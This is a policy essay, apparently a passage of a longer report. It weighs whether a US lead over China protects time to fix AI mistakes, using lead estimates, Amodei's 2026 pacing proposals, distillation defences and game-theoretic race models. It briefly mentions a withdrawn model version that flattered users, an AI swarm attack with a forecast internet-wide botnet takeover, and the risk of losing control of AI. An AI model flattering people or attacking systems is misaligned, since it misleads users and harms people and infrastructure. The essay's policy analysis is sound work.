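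Programme managers sometimes have reason not to look for mistakes in their own projects. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes over-optimism in US military purchasing partly to rivalry between the armed services and partly to managers who misrepresent their projects to win resources. Private investors may abandon a project that keeps missing its targets, whereas a government can keep funding it. This supports the claim that states discover errors late. But the managers compete for budgets much as firms compete for capital, so removing foreign rivals would not remove all the pressure.

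Open societies expose many state failures as well. *Machine Failing* (2024), which links military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software, discusses the navigation software of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. The ship collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The US Navy published its findings within months, and civilian investigators later issued their own report. But few governments could have concealed a collision in a busy shipping lane. A fault in a classified AI system that harmed nobody outside the programme would be much easier to hide.

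### How the pressure reaches firms

Private companies build the leading US models, so state rivalry leaves them less time to correct mistakes only if the government passes the pressure on to them. Brundage assumes that companies will stay in the lead with growing government support, such as security assistance, subsidies and help building data centres faster. He also expects government agencies to get most of their frontier systems from companies. A defence department that wants a system before a rival state has one could write an early delivery date into the contract.

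Governments can also pass on pressure by choosing not to regulate. If legislators accept the firms' warnings about China and drop a testing requirement, developers have less protected time to correct mistakes, even though no official has told them to hurry. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the legislators acted out of fear of China or because of the firms' lobbying.

Brundage's own evidence of lost testing time comes from commercial competition. Like the Financial Times, he found that testing before release had become much shorter by 2025. He accepts that better methods explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, developers would be fixing more of the known or easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Brundage expects the consequences to grow as governments adopt AI for national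 security, but slow procurement and a strong preference for human control may delay that adoption.

The gap between the countries' models is a further reason to doubt that state rivalry is a stronger pressure today than competition between firms. At the illustrative 15 days per round, a developer could complete three rounds of safety iteration in the seven weeks that a model typically holds the lead, and 14 in the seven months by which Chinese models trail. State rivalry therefore matters mainly for longer delays, such as the extra year or two that Amodei wants. That would allow 24 to 48 rounds but would use up the whole lead over Chinese models.

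Theft could quickly close the gap between US and Chinese models. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that frontier companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. A state that stole a model would catch up at once, unless it lacked the computing power to run and adapt it. A US government that takes this possibility seriously may feel pressed for time even when Chinese models look seven months behind.

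### What evidence would settle the premises

A government can make laws for its own firms, but there is no government above states. How these facts affect the time available to correct AI mistakes is an empirical question, and so is whether the claims about fear, secrecy and pressure on firms are true.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A national rule would relieve the pressure between firms | US developers test for longer once a rule binds them all | They look for ways round the rule and point to Chinese competitors |
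| Without an authority above them, states cannot relieve their rivalry | Governments refuse or break limits even when each could check the other | Rivals keep costly limits for years |
| States accept more risk because they fear losing | Officials shorten tests after a foreign advance, although the tests are no more efficient | Officials keep to the schedule, or lengthen it after an accident abroad |
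| Governments expose their errors later | Similar faults take longer to come to light in state programmes than in firms | The delays are about the same |
| Governments pass the pressure on to firms | Developers shorten tests to meet government deadlines | Government buyers demand longer tests than commercial customers do |

Some of this evidence would be hard to collect. A comparison of how long faults stay hidden would make governments look better than they are, because it would omit the failures they are still hiding. US developers also face both pressures, so a shorter test could result from either. Cases with only one pressure would be more informative, such as the Manhattan Project, which had a feared foreign rival but no commercial competitor.

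## The view that a national lead over rivals protects correction time

Some people who want AI development to slow down also want the United States to stay well ahead of China, because they regard the lead as time the country can use for safety work. A country whose developers are seven months ahead can stop for six months to repair its systems and still be in front when it starts again. Supporters of this view doubt that a country without a lead would be willing to stop, since it would fall behind its rival.

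People who hold this view accept much of what the other two camps believe. They agree that firms hurry one another, so they want rules that bind all the leading US developers. They also think China might not slow down in return, so they want a lead large enough to absorb the delay. They assume that the country in front will be more careful than the one behind, but they defend this assumption less often. If it is wrong, a longer lead gives nobody more time to correct mistakes.

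### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing* means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed. The word became common after July 2026, when employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories thought that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They also wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

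The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they said the world lacked (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Countries could use pacing tools whether or not one of them was ahead, so the letter is better support for pacing than for keeping a national lead.

In September, Amodei argued for both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars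 of damage. He did not explain how he reached this forecast.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.
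3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The second step depends most on the lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the US lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. He therefore wants Washington to protect that lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that his requests include ending sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds better protection against model theft and measures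 against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's output).

In November Amodei wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. thezvi takes this as an objection to a US pause while China continues, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, he wants a lead mainly because he doubts China would agree to stop; otherwise he has other reasons to keep building, such as the medical benefits he hopes for.

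Anthropic argued for a US lead before it argued for slowing down. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's work on national security policy, told the Senate in December 2025 that the United States had to maintain and extend its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the following May, warned that AI would soon be powerful enough for governments to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and might change the balance of power among nations. These are reasons to want a lead even if none of it is used for safety work. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

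### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI estimated the average US lead at seven months by comparing the public release dates of US and Chinese models that reached similar levels of capability. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that this understates the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to account for this, a figure it describes as a personal estimate.

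The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, instead estimates the US lead from AI computing power, or *compute*. ChinaTalk reports that the institute found the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It then used the past relationship between compute and capability to estimate that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds a little over three months.

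The institute estimated that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those 13 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured. This agreement is encouraging, but the evidence on distillation is scarce. The institute relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and errors in the two steps of the calculation could cancel each other out.

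It is also uncertain how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By the institute's figures, the same advantage would provide about 11 months. The post concludes that the burden of safety measures would be too small to affect the race. That is plausible for testing and reporting requirements, but running development at half speed would be a much larger burden.

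Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the gap in compute matters more than the gap between models. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, and that one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

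If Parrack's estimate is right, a US laboratory could match a Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. The estimate applies when the two laboratories have equally capable models. The advantage grows as AI does more of the research, so the estimate is partly a forecast.

Chinese laboratories were still about as far behind in June 2026 as they had been on average since 2023, although a laboratory that researches 1.9 times as fast as its rival should pull further ahead every month. The likely explanation is that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from following. ChinaTalk calls this *drafting*, after the cyclist who rides close behind another to meet less wind. A follower can distill the leader's models, use methods the leader has already shown to work, read about promising techniques, steal secrets, or wait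 a few months and buy the same training data for far less money.

### What a slowdown would cost

If Chinese progress depends partly on US progress, a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to learn from. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to support starting with domestic rules.

Suppose the leader runs at half speed for 12 months. It makes six months' worth of normal progress, so it gains six extra months to correct its systems before it reaches any given level of capability. The follower either keeps going at full speed or depends on copying the leader for half of its progress, in which case that half also slows to half speed.

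| Months of full-speed progress | Follower does not depend on copying | Half of the follower's progress depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress | 6 | 6 |
| Follower's progress | 12 | 9 |
| Reduction in the lead | 6 | 3 |
| What remains of a seven-month lead | 1 | 4 |

More generally, let the leader run at a fraction *s* of full speed for *T* months, and let *c* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on copying. Then:

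Extra correction time = *T* × (1 − *s*)

Reduction in the lead = *T* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

Each extra month of correction time shortens the lead by a month if the follower copies nothing, or by half a month if half the follower's progress depends on copying. The extra year that Amodei wants would use up 12 months of lead in the first case and six in the second, and two extra years would use up 24 or 12. A seven-month lead would cover one extra year only if the follower relied heavily on copying, and it would not cover two. This is why Lifland, who thinks the work needs many years, expects that an international agreement will be needed.

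The Institute for Progress did not estimate *c*. It found that distillation closes half of the *gap*, which is different from supplying half of China's *progress*. Parrack's figure allows a rough check. If Chinese laboratories' own research moves at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the US speed and the gap stays the same, the other 47% of their progress probably comes from copying. But this calculation treats a partly forecast speed as if it already applied, so copying's true share could be much smaller.

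The effect of less copying might also take time to appear, because a follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's published work to learn from. During a short slowdown, the lead could therefore shrink almost as fast as it would without any copying.

How much the lead shrinks also depends on what the US government restricts. ChinaTalk compares limits on inputs, such as compute for research, with rules that make developers hold finished models for longer before release. It expects limits on inputs to reduce the lead without eliminating it. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving US laboratories' compute would eventually set them back about three months. Release delays might take almost nothing off the lead over China, because Chinese laboratories cannot learn from a model they cannot access.

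ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and stay ahead. But delaying releases does not slow the growth of capability inside the laboratories. Both of OpenAI's breaches involved models working inside the company, so a longer delay before release would not have given it more time to prevent either.

### Whether a lead can last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. He notes that the performance gap between the best US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks it makes no sense to give up permanent safety rules for an advantage that disappears in months.

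His argument is strongest against governments that remove rules to go faster. Amodei wants more rules, so he could accept much of the argument. The percentages are also a poor measure of time, because a follower may need months to close the last two points on a difficult test. Individual advances do spread quickly, but US developers have stayed ahead by making new ones, and they can continue to as long as they keep whatever makes them faster.

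The US advantage over China is mainly in compute. The Decoder reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If these figures are right, the compute advantage could last much longer than any one model's lead. But Chhabra told the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and that it "meaningfully lags only" on compute. A US president could therefore give away much of the advantage by lifting the export controls.

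Developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users who try to extract it. Anthropic's early estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, is that these measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

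Coding ability will be hard to protect from copying. When an agent writes software, many of its actions happen on the customer's computer, where the customer can record them. A copier can check the code by running it, without seeing the model's reasoning. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, a Chinese firm that concentrated on coding by agents. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. Coding also lets a model help build its successor, so the skill for which extra correction time matters most may be the easiest to copy.

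Successful protection against copying would increase the US lead, but it would also make China's progress less dependent on US progress, so each month of US slowdown would use up more of that lead. Suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying today. A lead of 6.5 months would then allow 13 extra months of correction time. If US developers prevented all copying, the lead might eventually reach the 13 months that compute implies, but it would still allow only 13 extra months. Protection against copying might therefore do more for US power than for correction time.

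Theft of a model's weights would be worse. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take most or all of it overnight. He wants laboratories to use a slower pace to improve their security. He adds that a country with nine times its rival's compute could still run about nine times as many copies of the same model. That would help it defend itself and might let it pull ahead again, but in the meantime it would have lost its lead and the time to correct mistakes that the lead was supposed to provide.

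### Whether seeking a lead makes the race more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain decisive military superiority, its rivals could not safely let it finish, and might sabotage the project or start a war. A race would also make it more likely that the winner lost control of what it built. If the winner did keep control, the system would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States would be safer if it cooperated with China to control the technology.

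Supporters of pacing can reply that a lead of some months is different from decisive superiority, and that a leader moving at half speed should frighten its rival less than one moving as fast as it can. But the rival will be reassured only if it believes the leader has slowed down and will not use the lead for something else. The measures that protect the lead make this harder to believe. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's essay soon after he published it and called his plan a Cold War script. The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

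Those two aims are technically compatible, since fewer chips would slow China while the United States slowed itself. They are harder to reconcile politically, because China would have to cooperate on safety with a country that was trying to hold it back. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, so export controls have not prevented all cooperation. But an incident channel requires very little of either side, and its creation is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on its own progress.

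Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. A small advantage in models does not automatically bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest in applications, such as robots and factories, even while its models lag. If a lead of a few months in models brings less power than people assume, the United States would lose less by giving up some of that lead to correct mistakes. Bauschard also asks why Americans should expect to control AI powerful enough to make those other factors unimportant. Amodei himself warns of losing control of AI, and if that happened, the leading country would have no advantage left to protect.

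### Whether developers would spend the lead on safety

A lead makes it possible to wait, but a government may choose not to. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gives an estimate of the US lead close to Epoch's but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Trump has also rejected a slowdown. If officials think a seven-month lead is too short to give any of it up, they may think the same of a longer one, since a larger lead over China also means more power.

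Even if the government wanted to use the country's lead to slow down, the decision is, for now, up to separate firms. Those firms are often only weeks apart, so the national lead allows a long delay only if they slow down together, whether through a law, an agreement or, as some propose, a merger of their projects.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait before letting a new model help improve later ones is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less than a quarter of the extra year Amodei wants. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. The longer waits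 Amodei proposes would begin only after Congress acted.

Outsiders could test whether developers are using a lead to improve safety. A delay is better evidence if the developer gave independent evaluators its original schedule before announcing the change, because they could then confirm that the delay was real. The evaluators could also check how much compute and staff time moved from improving capabilities to alignment and security. They would need to classify the work themselves, since a developer could otherwise relabel its existing research. According to thezvi, evaluators have not yet received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

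Evaluators should also look at what the developer did with the time. If it used the time well, it should complete more rounds of safety iteration on each model, and outside tests should later find fewer serious faults. Evaluators would have to find that US capabilities had grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. A smaller gap with China would not be enough to show this, since Chinese laboratories might have sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is evidence against a slowdown. At that rate, progress that would have taken six weeks a year earlier takes only three.

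A change in the lead would be the clearest test. Suppose that tighter chip controls and better protection against copying increased the US lead from seven to 13 months. If developers were using the lead for safety, they should then spend longer testing their models or waiting before they train new ones. If their schedules stayed the same, the extra six months would have gone to something other than correcting mistakes.

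## What models of races predict for firms and for states

Supporters of a national lead expect the country in front to use some of its lead to work on safety. Since 2013 researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when a racer would do this. In their models each racer acts alone, and nobody can enforce an agreement. The same equations can describe companies or countries, so the models help show which differences between a firm and a state would change how much risk each takes.

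### A race between two teams

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, designed for a race to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a *capability*, a number for how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
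3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams.

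Enmity is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The model does not represent time explicitly, but it does represent the disadvantage of spending time on correction. A developer that completes more rounds of safety iteration reaches a higher safety level but gets a lower score. The lead is therefore measured in units of safety rather than months, so a team with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's and still tie.

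Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

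*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because a disaster would cost it everything. But if it goes above Δ/*e*, the follower will overtake. So the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity

This matches the formula in the original paper, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, also use.

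With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it loses, and it would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3 to win, so it gains nothing by trying. If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from losing and would accept almost any risk to win, so the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. The probability of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%, although neither team's skill has changed.

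### What makes a firm different from a state

In this model, races between firms differ from races between states only in the racers' enmity, their lead, their number and who suffers the disaster. The model leaves out laws and courts because it describes what happens when nobody enforces anything.

Enmity is the loss from defeat as a share of the loss from a disaster, so it can be the same between states as between firms, though people often assume it is higher between states. In the earlier example of skipped tests, both losses were ten times as large for the state as for the firm. The state and the firm therefore have the same enmity, 0.5, and with the same lead they would choose the same safety level.

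The size of the lead differs more clearly between firms and states. Suppose a US developer is seven weeks ahead of its nearest US competitor and seven months, or about 30 weeks, ahead of its nearest Chinese one. The second lead is more than four times as long, so the race between countries is more dangerous only if enmity between states is more than four times as high as enmity between firms.

If complete safety would delay progress by 100 weeks, the lead is 0.07 in the race between firms and 0.30 in the race between states. Firms with an enmity of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.35, and states with an enmity of 0.9 would choose 0.33. If enmity between firms is above about 0.23, their race is the more dangerous one for any enmity between states up to 1. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two races separately although a US developer is in both. Chinese theft of US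 models would also remove most of the lead between states. Still, the calculation shows that hostility has to be much stronger between states than between firms to offset the states' larger lead.

The leader's choice of safety level also depends on who suffers the disaster. Suppose a disaster hurts only the team that causes it, and the loser gets 1 − *e* whatever happens to the winner. The follower would then overtake only if *s* − Δ were greater than 1 − *e*, so the leader could choose a safety level of 1 − *e* + Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the safety level is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The follower is more willing to lose because a disaster caused by the leader would no longer hurt it. With an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 in both cases, since the loser gets nothing even if the winner avoids disaster.

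### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners, which lowers the risk. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 0.5.

| Probability of a disaster | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
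|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, partly because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams competing alone. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

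In every row, teams are safest when they do not know where they stand. Each cut in safety then adds only a little to a team's chance of winning, whereas a team that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut. Sarah Kreps thinks hidden progress is dangerous because states assume the worst about what they cannot see. The uninformed teams in the model differ from those states because they know the range of possible capabilities and do not imagine that their rivals are ahead. Under the model's formula, a government that wrongly believed its rival had drawn level would act as if Δ = 0 and choose no safety at all.

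Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, and they see trust between nations and groups as one way to reduce enmity. Another of their suggestions is merging teams, which reduces the number of racers.

### States that can wait

In that model, each team makes a single choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology with military or political uses. In each period, it can use the technology or wait for a chance to learn more. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A less powerful version that it understands better is safer. At the top level of knowledge, the technology carries no risk. Waiting therefore gives a state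 time to correct mistakes, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first.

One of their results is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, what the states do depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

- If each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind does not use the technology.
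- Above 20%, the leader also waits, and if the states draw level they use only the safer version.

If research lowered the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would therefore start using a version they had been avoiding. Each use would be safer, but they would use it much more, and the total risk would rise. A much larger improvement would bring the total down again. This increase in use in response to greater safety, called *risk compensation*, is weaker between bitter enemies. They are already willing to use the dangerous version, so making it safer is more likely to help.

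Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can greatly reduce the risk. This advice depends on states having a few distinct versions of the technology to choose from, so that a small improvement can tip them from one version to another. It applies best to a technology that governments are holding back because it is dangerous. It is a weaker reason to withhold research on frontier models, which developers already release.

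Stafford and colleagues' other main result is that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, which complicates the case for a national lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. The state that is behind has to use everything it knows to have a chance of winning, while a state that has drawn level can get the same performance from a version it understands better. This happens when enmity is high and the weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of success. Stafford and colleagues expect Britain would not gamble to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. A state that is far enough behind gives up, and the risk is then often at its lowest.

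If Chinese developers are behind but close enough to win by taking risks, a US lead could make China less careful. The leader may also hurry to win before the other side causes a disaster. Tighter export controls would reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to try, but could increase it if they held China back only a little. Nobody knows how large a gap would have each effect for AI, and Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap. They think lower enmity is a better aim, because in their model higher enmity never reduces the risk. They also study the least risky of the possible outcomes, so their results describe a race that goes comparatively well.

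### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states would not slow down however bad the possible disaster. In the model, two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost of *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state gains *V* while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both lose *D*.

Suppose *I* is 10, *V* is 60, *D* is 100 and π is one half. The expected results are:

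Deploy first: ½ × 60 − ½ × 100 − 10 = −30

Let the rival deploy first: −½ × 100 = −50

Both results are bad, but deploying first is better by 20. If the disaster is ten times as large, the results are −480 and −500, and deploying first is still better by 20. Both states lose the same amount whoever causes the disaster, so its size cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the values of *V* at which states rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example the region runs from 20 to 120, or from 20 to 1,020 with the larger disaster.

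The second line of the calculation assumes that the rival will deploy. A state that expected its rival to wait would compare −30 with 0 and wait too. Tan says he treats the rival's acceleration as a given because the race is already under way, and he contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which begins before the race. They found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI was greater than the advantage of being first. This assumption also separates Tan's model from the nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive as long as nobody else attacks, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

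Tan's claim that the size of the disaster does not matter depends on both the shared harm and the assumption that the risk of disaster is the same whichever state deploys. It does not hold for every race with a shared disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* the teams also share the harm, but the follower can win only by being less safe, so it has to weigh the extra danger. A worse disaster lowers enmity in that model, because defeat becomes less bad by comparison, and the leader chooses a higher safety level.

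When Tan allows the risks to differ, the size of the disaster matters again, and a larger disaster gives each state more reason to race. If each state thinks its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 0.5 and its rival's with a probability of 0.4, going first seems to reduce the probability of disaster by 0.1. That reduction is worth 10 when *D* is 100, and 100 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls this perceived benefit the *saviour premium* and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, so it applies to firms as well as to states. A racer that really is safer may reduce the risk by going first if the others would deploy anyway, but both racers can believe they are the safer one when at most one of them is.

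Tan predicts that smaller accidents will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. The pauses after the 2026 break-ins are only weak evidence against this, since a developer that stops for a few weeks has not given up the prize.

### Sharing the prize

If rivals take risks because the winner gets so much more than the loser, sharing the prize should make them more careful. In Tan's model, with the figures above, rivals would wait as long as society would want if the loser received about 45% of the prize. A penalty for unsafe deployment would also work, but the winner would have to set aside twice the cost of the disaster in advance. Tan accepts that no company or state could do this for a global catastrophe, though he thinks smaller penalties would help.

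Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, under which developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI, and show that it has the same effect as lower enmity. If the teams in the worked example pledge half the prize to causes they all value as much as their own profits, the pledge effectively halves their enmity. The leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 1 when enmity starts at 0.4, and from 0.2 to 0.4 when it starts at 1. The effect is smaller if the teams care less about the causes. If they value them only 60% as much as their own profits, the safety level in the second case rises only to 0.32.

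This remedy suits firms better than states. Bova and colleagues assume that the racers can divide the prize, and profits are easy to divide. Two governments cannot easily share military superiority, because each wants it as protection against the other. A court can also make a firm keep its promise, unless the firm has become too powerful for courts to control.

### Firms competing for a commercial prize

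Firms can also have reason to race when they expect it to leave them worse off. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found this in a model of companies racing to build AGI. A company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning about states, and it suggests that such a race can start without military rivalry if there is a large prize and a disaster that nobody can avoid by staying out.

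In their model, when more firms compete, each puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. If one firm convincingly commits to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can benefit. Limits on computing power sometimes backfire, because when there are few firms, extra resources may let them do more work on safety as well as on capability. The three researchers also offer a commercial reason for companies to ask for regulation, since a common rule would free each of them from having to keep up.

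*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Slower progress gives safety research more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them hope to gain, but a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

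| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that delays completion by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
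| A common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference between racing and a common rule by asking how much an extra month must reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the reduction must be 0.25%, which only makes up for getting the rewards later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points make up for the later rewards, 0.5 arise because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 arise because a month's delay gives competitors a better chance of winning the prize.

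The contest's effect on the total risk is harder to state because the contest and the neglected danger make each other worse. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. In a version where racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the neglected danger matters slightly more than the contest.

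These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and then made the contest just strong enough to produce that behaviour. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but not whether it really is that strong. The calculation also leaves out what customers and patients would lose by waiting, so the 69 months are not a recommendation.

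The model is more informative about the difference between one firm's restraint and a rule for all firms. If one of the three laboratories slows almost to a stop, the others reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three had the same limit. Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that competitors can respond to restraint by slowing down, but finds the response small. In versions with a smaller prize, competitors speed up when one laboratory slows down slightly. These results support Amodei's wish for longer waits to bind his competitors as well.

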